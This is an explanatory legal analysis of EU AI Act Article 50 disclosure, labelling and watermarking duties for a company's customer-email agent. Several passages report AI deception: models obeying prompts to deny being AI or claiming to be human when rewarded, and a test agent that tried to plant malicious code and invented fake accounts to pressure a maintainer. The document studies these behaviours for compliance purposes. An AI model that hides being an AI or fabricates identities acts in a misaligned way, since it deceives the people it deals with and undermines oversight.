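The Commission's examples of obvious cases include an internal assistant, for instance in procurement or IT support, for employees who are properly trained and know they are using AI. The wholesaler's salespeople fit this description when they ask the agent for an account summary. They know the tool, they opened it themselves, and the company controls who has access. A new temporary worker who gets an answer from the agent in the staff chat may not, so the exception depends on training everyone who can reach the tool.

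Customers are in a different position because they wrote to an address that people have answered for years, and the reply looks much like earlier ones. The Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that fall outside the exception, because people may think a human wrote the replies. The wholesaler would have only a weak argument that its customers' professional status brings a shared mailbox within the exception. A provider may assume more knowledge when users are professionals, but anyone can write to the mailbox, including an elderly café owner, and experience in catering does not help a person recognise text from a language model.

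Article 50(1) requires no disclosure to a trained staff approver if the use of AI is obvious to them, but in paragraph 31 the Commission wants agents to identify themselves at key steps to the people instructing them. The exception would normally prevail because it is part of the statute. The wholesaler should still keep the line on the approval screen, because an approver may know that the company uses an agent without knowing which sentences on the screen came from it.

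### Who builds the disclosure and who can remove it

The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, but the deployer makes many of the decisions that determine whether a customer sees a label. The deployer writes the email templates, names the agent, chooses the picture in the chat window and sets the autonomy level for each task.

Suppose a company buys a finished agent that puts a label at the top of every email, and a marketing manager deletes the label from the template because it looks ugly. The provider must ensure that people are effectively informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it, so it may have designed the system badly if the label is this easy to remove. Article 50(1) places no matching duty on the deployer. Consumer law on misleading practices may apply to the deployer in some cases, but it offers little protection to a restaurant that buys as a business.

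Changing an agent's autonomy level can change whether disclosure is required. Suppose accounts staff at this company carefully review each reminder and send it under their own names. The customers are then dealing with the staff, and the reminders may need no disclosure. If a manager later moves first reminders under €500 to automatic release, the agent deals with those customers directly and the duty applies, but the provider has no reason to know about the change. To avoid relying on that knowledge, the provider can make the label the default at every level and allow its removal only for messages that a person has reviewed and sent.

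Although the wholesaler holds both roles, its developers build the agent while managers in sales and accounts edit templates and change autonomy levels, so an edited template could leave out the label. The wholesaler could prevent this by having the gate insert the label after the template is complete. A manager who wanted to change the label would then need a developer to alter the gate, and the company could log that change as it does a change of autonomy level.

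### Why disclosure should not depend on the model

A simpler method is to tell the model in its prompt to identify itself as an AI, but experiments give good reasons not to rely on this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built *RealityTest* to test whether models identify themselves as AI when people try to find out. In five languages, 784 people from 49 countries typed or spoke what they would ask in situations where they were unsure whether they were dealing with an AI. The researchers put the resulting 3,152 questions to 17 text models and six speech models.

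When people asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The choice of model explained 10–18% of the variation in the answers, while the wording of the question explained 26–37%. A company that tests its agent only with "Are you a robot?" therefore learns little about how the agent will respond to the same question in other words. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, are no longer current, and newer ones may disclose more often.

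Only 31% of the participants asked directly whether they were dealing with an AI. Others asked whether the other party was married, proposed a video call or requested a cupcake recipe. Even if a model disclosed in 92% of direct cases, direct questions alone would inform only about 29 of every 100 people who had doubts (0.31 × 0.92). A label at the top of the message reaches all of these people, as well as customers who have no doubts and so would not ask.

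The same test shows how easily a deployer can switch disclosure off. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the prompt reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27% across all models. One Claude Opus model dropped from nearly 90% to below 5%. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found that all eight leading models tested obeyed an instruction to hide that they were AI. Without any instruction, seven of the eight claimed to be human when the task rewarded it. The second result should concern businesses more, because many business tasks carry such a reward. For example, an agent collecting invoice payments might do better if customers believe a person is waiting for the money.

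AISI (2026) also described a much more serious case in its October account. In July 2026, an agent it was testing on a cybersecurity exercise tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the deception to the agent's persistence at a difficult task.

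AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and the agent may have believed that the people were part of a simulation. These conditions were very different from those of a company mailbox, so the incident cannot be used to estimate how often a business agent would pose as a person. It does show that an agent can invent human identities without being instructed to.

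Questioning the model beforehand would not have been a reliable safeguard either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So an agent's assurance that it always identifies itself is weak evidence that it will.

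AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The same principle applies to disclosure, which is another reason for the gate, rather than the model, to add the label. But a label on outgoing mail would not have stopped the agent in AISI's test, because that agent opened its own accounts elsewhere. The wholesaler must also prevent its agent from registering accounts, changing its sender name or posting on websites the company has not approved.

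Some disclosure still depends on the model, because a customer may mistake the agent for a colleague called Anna despite a fixed label. Software can recognise a direct question about whether the customer is dealing with an agent and insert a prepared answer, but it will miss many indirect questions. The wholesaler should test the model's answers with questions that real customers have asked, and treat those answers as an addition to the label.

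### How disclosure affects trust

Companies have a commercial reason to dislike labels. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently trusted people and organisations less when they disclosed using AI than when they did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona article. Trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients when graphic designers disclosed it.

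Trust still fell when the disclosure was softened to say that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. Trust also fell among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but by less.

Trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. A company with many customers will find discovery hard to avoid for long. If each of 500 customers has a 1% chance of finding out in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. That customer can tell others or complain to the authority. The 1% is invented, but even at 0.5% the chance is about 92%.

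These experiments concern people and firms that disclose using AI for their work, which is not quite the same as labelling an agent. The difference may matter because of why disclosure reduces trust. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure made the work seem less typical, the person less committed to it and the result less authentic, and trust then declined. If that explanation is right, labelling an order confirmation should reduce trust in the wholesaler very little, since few customers expect anyone to write one by hand. Labelling an apology to a restaurant whose oven failed an hour before a wedding dinner could reduce it much more. That is a reason to have an employee write the apology instead of sending an agent's apology without a label.

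In a 547-participant experiment that comes closer to business mail, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins compared written messages attributed to different types of author. They found an "AI penalty" both for messages created wholly by AI and for those written with AI assistance. Calling the agent's emails "AI-assisted" might therefore not spare the company the penalty, and it would also be inaccurate.

The law is meant to produce trust that fits the system, so a loss of trust isn't necessarily a failure. If customers check a quoted price more carefully because an agent sent it, the label is useful. But some of the loss has little to do with quality. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". It also cites a study by Rae in which participants trusted the quality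 of the text equally in both cases but thought creators who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. Such reactions penalise the sender without helping readers spot a wrong invoice.

Concealment can also create trust that people would probably withhold if they knew the truth. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants exchanged messages for seven days with a human partner and an AI partner told never to reveal that it was an AI. At the end, they trusted the AI partner more. A scam that builds an emotional bond is very different from a message about an overdue invoice, but the result shows why the law does not rely on the sender's self-interest to ensure disclosure.

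None of these results measures whether customers pay later, order less or ask for a person more often when a company's agent identifies itself. The wholesaler can't lawfully test this by removing the label for half its customers, but it can compare two adequate labels, such as one that only identifies the agent and one that also gives an employee's telephone number. It can then record how long customers take to pay and how many call.

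## When human review removes the duty to disclose or label

Labels can reduce customers' trust in a company, so companies have a reason to look for messages they may send without them. The AI Act can allow this when a person has reviewed the text. Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction with an AI system, so a message that an employee reviews and sends can fall outside it. Article 50(4) requires a label on certain published texts unless a person has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility. The act's requirement for machine-readable marking has no such exception for human review.

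### The human sender under Article 50(1)

The exclusion in Article 50(1) comes from the word "directly", as the article does not mention review. The European Commission takes the word to rule out cases where a person passes on what the AI produced, and gives the example of a customer-service employee who uses an AI tool to help write to customers.

In many mailboxes, an agent answers some customers and employees answer others. For such services, the Commission wants companies to disclose each AI-generated output unless it has been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". It adds that companies should not use the mere possibility of human review to get around this duty.

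Both sentences are new. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (May 2026) already excluded an employee using an AI writing tool, but had no rule for an agent whose mail passes through an approval queue. A company could have argued that the queue made all its mail indirect, whether or not anyone looked at it. The final text rules out that argument by exempting a message from disclosure only if a person properly reviews it, sends it, and is the customer's main contact.

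The Commission defines none of these three conditions. An authority would probably assess proper review by borrowing from the detailed standard for published text. "Main interlocutor" presumably means the person the customer is actually dealing with, and the obvious evidence is whose name is on the message, who reads the reply and who handled the earlier correspondence. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Always read the label* (2026), reads the guidelines the same way on the main point, that the duty does not disappear just because a human may review or contribute to an agent's output.

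The exclusion also rests only on the Commission's interpretation of the word "directly", whereas the exception in Article 50(4) is part of the statute. A court could interpret the word differently.

### Which texts count as published

Article 50(4) applies to deployers and covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even if they need a subscription. Private business correspondence and internal documents do not qualify. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, environmental protection, consumer safety, and financial or economic developments that may be a subject of public debate.

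Most of what the wholesaler's agent writes is therefore outside Article 50(4), but a company that lets its agent write for the website or a newsletter can quickly come within the article's scope.

| Text written by an agent | Label needed if nobody reviews it? |
|---|---|
| Payment reminder or reply to a customer | Not under Article 50(4), because it is private correspondence; Article 50(1) may still require disclosure |
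| Notice on the staff intranet | No, because it is internal |
| Description of a fryer in the web shop | No, if it makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |
| Website notice that a gas fryer may leak | Very likely, because it informs the public about safety |
| Newsletter on new food-hygiene rules, open to any subscriber | Probably, because it informs a broad readership about public health |
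| Report for investors on a listed company's website | Yes; the Commission uses this example itself |

The newsletter is the least certain of these. emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run* (2026), an article in the email trade press, treats routine marketing copy as outside the duty and newsletters that work as public-interest publications as closer to falling under it. If the wholesaler sends its hygiene newsletter only to existing customers, it would have a weak argument that they form a closed group, because there would be several thousand recipients who don't know one another.

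Whether the duty applies depends on the date of publication. An article that an agent drafted in June 2026 needs a label if the company published it in September without review, but not if the company published it in July.

### What counts as review

A published text does not need the label if either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

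The Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking the facts is the minimum. Editorial control means that whoever is responsible, such as an editor-in-chief, can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. These do not count:

- correcting spelling or grammar
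- having an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text
- automated review, including review by another AI system
- cursory approval without engaging with the content

The Commission also gives an example that combines several of these. An article needs a label if one AI system writes it, another reviews and edits it, and a human editor checks the grammar. A sustainability report on a listed company's website needs no label if professionals in a relevant function, such as compliance, have reviewed it.

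The wholesaler would need someone who knows the product to review the gas fryer notice. The reviewer should compare the model numbers with the manufacturer's warning, check the manufacture dates, and make sure the instructions to owners are correct. Someone from marketing who only judges whether the notice is well written has not reviewed it in this sense.

*Show your work* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, says the guidelines also require the reviewer to have enough time and information. The guidelines' passages on review contain no such requirement. It is still good advice, since nobody can check the facts in a safety notice in ten seconds or without the manufacturer's warning.

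Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The Commission wants the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or function to be easy to find, and accepts listing them in a website's terms and conditions. It is stricter about disclosure under Article 50(1), where a notice found only in the terms and conditions is insufficient. The wholesaler could name itself or its head of product safety.

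### Changes after sign-off

If an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after human sign-off, the Commission treats the result as AI-generated, and any substantive change voids the exception. The draft guidelines did not include this rule.

Companies can easily break this rule without noticing. Suppose the head of product safety approves the fryer notice in Dutch, and the agent then translates it into French, shortens it for social media and rewrites the headline for search engines. All three versions are new AI text that nobody has reviewed. The Commission accepts an AI-supported translation of an article if a person has reviewed the translation, so the French version needs its own review by someone who can read French.

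The rule is somewhat unclear about small changes. "Modify" could cover correcting a comma, but only a "substantive" intervention voids the exception, so correcting a comma probably doesn't void it. A gate can't reliably distinguish substantive changes from minor ones, and using a language model to do so would let an AI system decide whether the human review still holds. It is simpler to lock the text at approval with the same kind of hash that protects approved emails. Proofreading, translation and shortening then have to happen before approval, and any later AI change sends the text back to the reviewer.

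The Commission states this rule only for published text, but it makes sense for emails as well. Suppose an approver checks a reminder for €1,240 and the restaurant pays €400 before the email goes out. If the agent then rewrites the reminder to demand €840 and apologises for the confusion, no person has reviewed the new version, so the gate should hold it again.

### One reminder, five ways of sending it

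The reminder for €1,240 shows how the exclusion in Article 50(1) works. The agent writes the same text each time, and the reader is a bookkeeper at the restaurant who has never dealt with the agent. Article 50(4) does not apply because the email is private correspondence.

| How the reminder goes out | Who examines it | Who sends it and gets the reply | Disclosure under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
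| Automatically | Nobody | The agent | Required |
| After four hours at the gate without a response | Nobody | The agent | Required |
| After an approver clicks "approve" | The approver, perhaps | The agent | Required if the approver did not properly review it; otherwise unsettled |
| From an employee's own account, after editing | The employee | The employee | Not required if the employee checked the substance |
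| From an employee's own account, after the employee asked for a draft | The employee, presumably | The employee | Not required |

**Timeout.** The second version is the clearest example of what the Commission wants to prevent. An approver could have stopped the reminder, but nobody did anything, and an unused chance to review does not count as review, whether the gate waits four hours or four days. A gate that rejects unanswered messages avoids the problem because nothing leaves the company without a decision.

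If the approver clicks once without reading, the reminder needs disclosure, because nobody has properly reviewed it. The case is harder if the approver compares the balance with the accounting software and reads the restaurant's latest emails before clicking. The wholesaler could argue that this person decided to send exactly this message, and that software transmits every email anyway, so clicking "approve" is equivalent to clicking "send". But the message carries the agent's name, and the bookkeeper's reply goes to the agent. The approver can hardly be the main interlocutor when the customer cannot see them.

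The wholesaler would have a better case for not disclosing if the reminder carried the approver's name and the reply went to the approver. Even then, an authority could say that the agent sent the reminder. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the wholesaler should disclose.

An employee who reviews the reminder, edits it, sends it and handles the reply is doing what the Commission describes. But an authority that applied the standard for published text would not accept an edit as review if the employee changed "Dear Sir" to "Dear Ms Peeters" and never looked at the balance.

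The exclusion also covers only this message. If the bookkeeper disputes the invoice and the agent replies from the shared mailbox, that reply needs a label.

An employee who asks for a draft and sends it is using the kind of assistance tool that the Commission excludes. The agent interacts with the employee, not with the bookkeeper. Who started the work seems irrelevant, so the last two versions have the same outcome even if the agent wrote every word.

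In the Commission's example of the assistance tool, the employee does not have to read the draft. Someone who asks for a reminder, pastes it into an email unread and sends it therefore arguably needs no disclosure, while an approver who spends two minutes on the same text before clicking "approve" arguably does. On this reading, the duty to disclose depends more on who sends the message than on who reads it, though an authority might close this gap by requiring proper review in both cases.

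### The incentive for nominal approval

An exemption for reviewed messages rewards a company for having employees take real responsibility for its mail, but it may also tempt the company to have them approve messages without properly reading them. If an employee earning €30 an hour spends three seconds approving each of 400 messages a day, the work takes 20 minutes and costs €10. Reading each message for 30 seconds costs €100. If either were enough to remove the label, a company that cared only about avoiding the label would choose the three-second approval.

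The word "properly" formally excludes approvals given without reading, but a customer can't tell whether anyone reviewed an email or just clicked "approve". Enforcement would therefore depend on the company's own records. A 120-word reminder takes about 30 seconds to read, so a log showing hundreds of three-second approvals would be evidence against the company. A company without such a log would find it hard to show that anyone had reviewed the emails.

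Approval can become nominal without any cynicism, as approvers come to trust the agent. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, reports that 22 of 63 participants (35%) had high trust in the system's summaries without further checking, after a short time using it. It warns that a checkpoint people click through gives the appearance of oversight without its substance. Under Article 50(1), such an approver would also have deprived the customer of the label, which might have prompted the customer to check the balance.

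Dropping the label may bring a smaller commercial gain than a manager expects. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated their trust in commenters whose comments carried different source labels or none. The average ratings were 3.69 for "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human", 2.93 for "AI" and 2.83 for no label. The confidence intervals of the last three overlap, so omitting the label brought no measurable advantage over naming the AI. A reminder from a familiar supplier is different, because the reader will probably assume a person wrote it.

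### The case for labelling everything

The wholesaler could avoid these questions by labelling everything its agent drafts, regardless of who reviews it. It would then not have to prove that a review was proper, or revisit the label whenever a task's autonomy level changed.

Evidence also suggests that labelling some messages changes how people read the others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which items without a credibility warning became more credible to participants when other items carried one, even after the researchers had explained the policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result for news images, where labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. If the wholesaler labels its automatic reminders but not those that an approver clicked through,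 customers may check the unlabelled ones less carefully, although these can contain the same mistakes because even conscientious approvers miss many errors.

Readers are unlikely to recognise AI involvement without a label. In the experiment reported in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants could barely tell AI-altered posts from the originals, and when in doubt they assumed that a human had written them.

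The main argument against a universal label is that it can also mislead. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were correct. Its authors think that readers took the label to mean that AI had produced the whole text without human supervision. An employee who spends ten minutes rewriting an agent's draft apology would have good reason to object to such a label. If every message carries the same label, customers also can't use it to tell a checked balance from an unchecked one.

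More precise wording would solve the second problem, for example "An AI agent drafted this message, and Maria Keller in accounts checked it." The wholesaler should use it only if Keller did check the message, since a false claim of review is worse than none. It should not expect the wording to win back much trust. *Unspectacular Feed* also cites a study of news articles in which detailed disclosures, including details of human oversight, led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and their subscriptions. With a payment reminder, it is good for the customer to check the balance.

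It is uncertain how much a universal label would reduce trust. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites a study of emails in which people trusted the writers less when they learned that AI had been involved, although what they said about AI did not always match how they reacted. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* recounts an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. This suggests that consistency might help, but the wholesaler's customers will go on seeing a mixture, because its employees and other suppliers still write some of the mail.

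The most practical rule for the wholesaler is to label messages according to the account that sends them. Everything sent through the agent's mail tool gets the label, with or without approval, and mail that employees send from their own accounts does not need one. Software can apply this rule without judging how carefully anyone has read the message. Some properly reviewed reminders that might have been exempt will be labelled, but that is a minor drawback compared with having to decide whether one-click approval counts as review, which is unsettled. Employees who send the agent's drafts from their own accounts still have to check them.

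Messages still need the same checks once they are labelled. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey about working with AI, found that 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient, who had to verify or redo what the sender had not reviewed. Fourteen of them objected to notes such as "AI-generated, please verify", which one called subcontracting the work to the reader. This group is small and was describing colleagues. A restaurant owner who has to find the error in a labelled reminder has even more reason to complain, so the wholesaler should not relax its rules for holding messages just because every message now has a label.

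## Machine-readable marking of what agents produce

The label on the wholesaler's mail is for people to read. Article 50(2) of the AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. This duty falls on the wholesaler as the agent's provider. A hotel's mail program could then use the mark to sort or flag the agent's messages without interpreting the label at the top.

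Marking and detection are two halves of one duty. The European Commission considers a mark insufficient if people who may see the content have no means of checking for it. The technical solution must also have four qualities, as far as is technically feasible and with regard to cost:

- Effective: it lets people distinguish the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: it gives accurate results under normal conditions.
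- Robust: it still works after ordinary changes to the content and after deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: it works across different providers' systems.

According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, no existing solution has all four.

### How the marks work

Metadata is information attached to a file, separate from its visible content. When the agent writes a letter as a PDF, the wholesaler's software can add a field that marks the text as AI-generated. Any program that supports the field can read it. But anyone can change the field, and copying the text into another document does not copy the field.

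A digital signature reveals changes to a letter or its metadata. The software calculates a hash of both and signs it with a private key that only the wholesaler holds. The recipient's program uses the matching public key to confirm who signed and that nothing has changed since. Chan (2025) points out in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that without this check, an attacker could mark genuine human messages as AI-generated. A salesperson's promise of a discount could then look like the agent's mistake. A signature can't help if someone removes it together with the metadata, because the file then looks as if it never had a mark.

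A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at most points several tokens would fit. In one common method, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model favour green tokens too slightly for readers to notice. A detector with the same key repeats the split at each position and counts the green tokens. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, so a clearly higher share suggests a watermark.

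If the model picks green tokens 60% of the time, a text of n tokens should contain about 0.1n more green tokens than the 0.5n expected in ordinary text. The standard deviation of the green count in ordinary text is 0.5√n. The watermark's strength is the surplus divided by this standard deviation, or 0.2√n, so doubling the strength takes four times as much text.

| Length | Green tokens expected | Strength in standard deviations | Chance that ordinary text has as many |
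|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 60 | 2.0 | about 1 in 35 |
| 200 tokens | 120 | 2.8 | about 1 in 350 |
| 400 tokens | 240 | 4.0 | about 1 in 25,000 |

Business messages are harder to watermark than these figures suggest because much of their wording is fixed, such as the customer's name, the invoice number and the amount. If half the tokens are fixed, the overall green share drops to 55%. A 200-token message then has about 110 green tokens, and roughly one in 11 unwatermarked messages of that length has at least as many. Reaching the strength of the last row would take 1,600 tokens, or several pages of text, while a 120-word payment reminder has about 160.

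Editing weakens the pattern further. An approver who rewrites half of a draft removes about half of the signal, and a paraphrase or translation can remove nearly all of it.

Watermarking text as the model writes it requires access to the model's choice of tokens, which the company running the model normally controls. The wholesaler could instead add a watermark afterwards, for example by swapping synonyms, but it would have to do so before an approver reads the message. A later swap would break the hash that locks the approved text, and replacing "may" with "must" in a payment reminder could change what the wholesaler is threatening.

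### What the Code of Practice asks for text

A voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, contains the most specific instructions. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, distinguish containerised text, which sits in a structured file such as a PDF or Word document, from free-form text, a bare sequence of characters with nowhere to put metadata. They also exempt text of under 200 tokens from watermarking, since current techniques do not work on it with even basic reliability. This gives four cases:

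| Text | Marks the Code requires |
|---|---|
| In a file, 200 tokens or more | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| In a file, under 200 tokens | Signed metadata |
| Free-form, 200 tokens or more | A watermark |
| Free-form, under 200 tokens | None |

The Code does not specify whether email is containerised or free-form text. Its glossary lists text in HTML files as containerised and text shown on a website as free-form, and many emails are HTML documents that people read as plain text. It is safer for the wholesaler to assume that its emails can carry metadata, since they have header lines. A header line stating that an AI system generated the message takes almost no work to add, and the signature that many mail servers already add to outgoing mail can cover it. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy an authority. IPTC thinks that C2PA, a standard for signed information about a file's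 origin, is the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata, but C2PA was designed for media files and documents.

If an authority treated the reminder as free-form text, the Code would not require a mark on it. The act, however, has no 200-token threshold, and the Commission's guidelines exclude only much shorter outputs, such as single words, captions and data labels. A company that follows the Code can cite the exemption, but one that doesn't would have to argue that a reliable mark is technically infeasible. That argument is convincing for a watermark but less so for a header line.

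Bontcheva and colleagues accept a log of the agent's full output only as a supplement to other marks. The gate's records therefore don't replace marking, though the wholesaler could use them to confirm whether its agent wrote a particular email.

How much a customer gains from these marks depends on the Code's rules on detection. A provider must offer a free way to check for its marks, though one with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if its running costs are substantial. The provider must delete any text submitted for checking immediately afterwards, which matters for private documents such as an unpaid invoice. But it may limit the check for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists and researchers, because a wrong result could mislead the public. The restaurant owner may therefore be unable to test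 a long email for a watermark and have to rely on the visible label.

Each watermark also needs its own detector, so someone who doesn't know which model produced a text would have to try one detector after another. Signatories must address this by 2 February 2027, for instance by passing queries between detectors or adding a public signpost to the content that names the right detector.

In September, the European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories to the section for providers of the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency and 192 to the section for deployers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so a company that rents a leading model may well be dealing with a signatory. Google names C2PA and its own watermark, SynthID, as part of its work in this area (Massin, 2026).

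Even if a model maker has signed the Code, the text the wholesaler receives may not be marked. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the first draft of the Code would have required signatories that make models to mark at the model level, but the final version only encourages it. The wholesaler should therefore ask its supplier whether text from the rented service carries a watermark, in which languages, and who can run the detector. The wholesaler may use the supplier's marks, detector and test results, but it remains responsible for the outcome.

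The wholesaler could also sign the Code itself. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that chooses other measures must show they are adequate, and the authorities in different countries will assess this individually. For a firm with 180 staff, following a published list is probably easier than defending its own method. However, signing also commits the firm to testing and documentation, and is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

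### Why a reviewed email still needs a mark

Article 50(2) has three exceptions: standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter the input, and systems the law authorises for dealing with crime. Human review is not among them. Nor does it help that an employee wrote part of the message, because the Commission counts a mixture of human and AI-generated material as synthetic content. The visible and machine-readable signs can therefore come apart:

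| Output | Visible disclosure or label | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the agent sends automatically | Required | Required |
| Reminder that an employee properly reviews and sends as the customer's main contact | Not required | Required |
| Gas fryer notice that the head of product safety has reviewed and the company takes responsibility for | Not required | Required |
| Account summary for a trained salesperson | Not required | Probably required |
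| Employee's own email after the agent corrected the spelling | Not required | Not required |

The second row is awkward in practice. Suppose the agent drafts a long reply to a complaint, and an employee checks it, copies it into an ordinary email and sends it. Copying the text loses the metadata. A watermark would survive unless the employee changed too much, which is one reason the Code calls for both where possible. The wholesaler could keep the metadata by giving employees a "send from my account" button that adds the header line.

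The mark also weakens the commercial case for leaving out the label. Even if the law requires no disclosure, a customer's mail program may one day flag a message signed by Maria Keller as AI-generated. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that such a discovery could reduce trust in the wholesaler more than a label would, so the message might as well name both the agent and Keller.

The Commission lists AI-generated translations among the minor changes that need no mark, so the agent can translate an employee's Dutch letter into French without marking it. Under Article 50(4), however, an AI translation made after sign-off needs its own human review to be exempt from labelling. The difference makes some sense, because marking depends on whether the AI changed the meaning, while labelling depends on whether a person checked the result. A company therefore needs separate rules for marking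 and labelling translations.

### Business data outside the duty

Much of what an agent produces in a company is not meant for human readers, and the Commission leaves most of it outside Article 50(2).

- **Extracted data.** The duty does not cover internal analysis that extracts and structures data without summarising it. When the wholesaler's agent copies the number, amount and due date from a supplier's invoice into the accounting software, it needs no mark. When it writes a paragraph on the customer's payment habits, it has produced a summary, and the exclusion no longer applies.
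- **Source code.** This includes database queries, configuration files and the comments that form part of a program.
- **Messages between agents.** The agent can ask a supplier's agent about stock levels without marking the question, provided that software alone processes it. If the supplier's system also shows the exchange to a salesperson, the exclusion fails. The wholesaler can't see what happens at the other end, so it is safer to mark any message written in full sentences.

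A further exemption covers what the Commission calls industrial or "business to business" applications. It applies only if the output meets three conditions together:

1. It is strictly technical, such as an engineering design, technical instructions or internal process documentation.
2. Only a limited, predefined group of people will use it, acting professionally within the provider's or deployer's organisation.
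3. It is not meant to leave the company or be usable by outsiders, and safeguards such as access controls prevent foreseeable misuse.

Despite its name, the exemption does not cover the wholesaler's correspondence with hotels, however technical, because a document that one business sends to another fails the third condition.

Suppose the agent writes a note for the wholesaler's repair staff on replacing a fryer's thermostat. The note is technical, eight people can open it, and it is for internal use, so it appears to meet all three conditions. A month later, a hotel's technician emails the shared mailbox to ask how to replace the thermostat, and the agent proposes to attach the note. Although the text hasn't changed, the note is now meant to leave the company, so the wholesaler can no longer rely on the exemption.

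By holding internal documents, the external-communication gate provides part of the safeguard that the third condition requires. It is also the last point at which software can add a missing mark. The gate could add signed metadata to the file before releasing the note, but a watermark is harder to add then because it changes the wording. Marking every document when the agent creates it is simpler and avoids having to predict which ones will leave. It also covers routes that bypass the gate, such as an employee forwarding the note from a personal mailbox.

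The wholesaler faces a further obstacle because the Commission excludes public and consumer-facing systems from this exemption, and the agent that wrote the thermostat note also answers a mailbox that anyone can write to. An authority might treat the whole agent as public-facing and require marks on its internal documents too. A separate agent without access to outgoing mail would have a stronger claim to the exemption. The account summary in the table above has a different problem. It describes a customer's payments and complaints, which is hardly "strictly technical", even if nobody outside sales ever sees it.

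### Whether an agent's actions need a mark

Agents also click buttons, place orders and make payments. Chan, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, argued in November 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines, that Article 50(2) probably required providers to mark web requests and browser actions. A web request is the message a program sends to a website to fetch a page or submit a form.

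Chan's legal argument starts from the word "outputs". Article 50(2) identifies the systems it covers by the content they generate, but then requires providers to mark "the outputs of the AI system". The act's definition of an AI system includes decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments among its examples of outputs, and a purchase fits that description. The list begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive. Agents' actions also often take the form of text, which Article 50(2) expressly names.

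Chan also argues from purpose. People may take agents' likes and shares for genuine opinion, and a mark would let a platform filter or count them. Marking can be technically simple, for example a line in the web request stating that an AI generated it. Chan concedes that marking everything a model produces, such as the probabilities it calculates for the next token, would be pointless, so even this reading needs some limit.

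The Commission took the opposite view in July 2026. An agent's action needs a mark only if its output is AI-generated text, audio, image or video that people perceive. Web requests and browser actions that people are not meant to perceive directly do not count as synthetic content, nor do the agent's intermediate reasoning steps. The guidelines define text as something that humans can read for its meaning, which answers the point that software represents actions as text.

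The Commission's reading fits the article's focus on synthetic content and gives companies a workable limit. Chan has the stronger argument about the bare word "outputs", which the guidelines in effect narrow to content. The guidelines are also less convincing on likes and ratings, because an agent's unseen click changes a visible number that can mislead people much as an invented comment can. A court could still side with Chan, but for now a company that follows the guidelines has little reason to expect an authority to require it to mark clicks.

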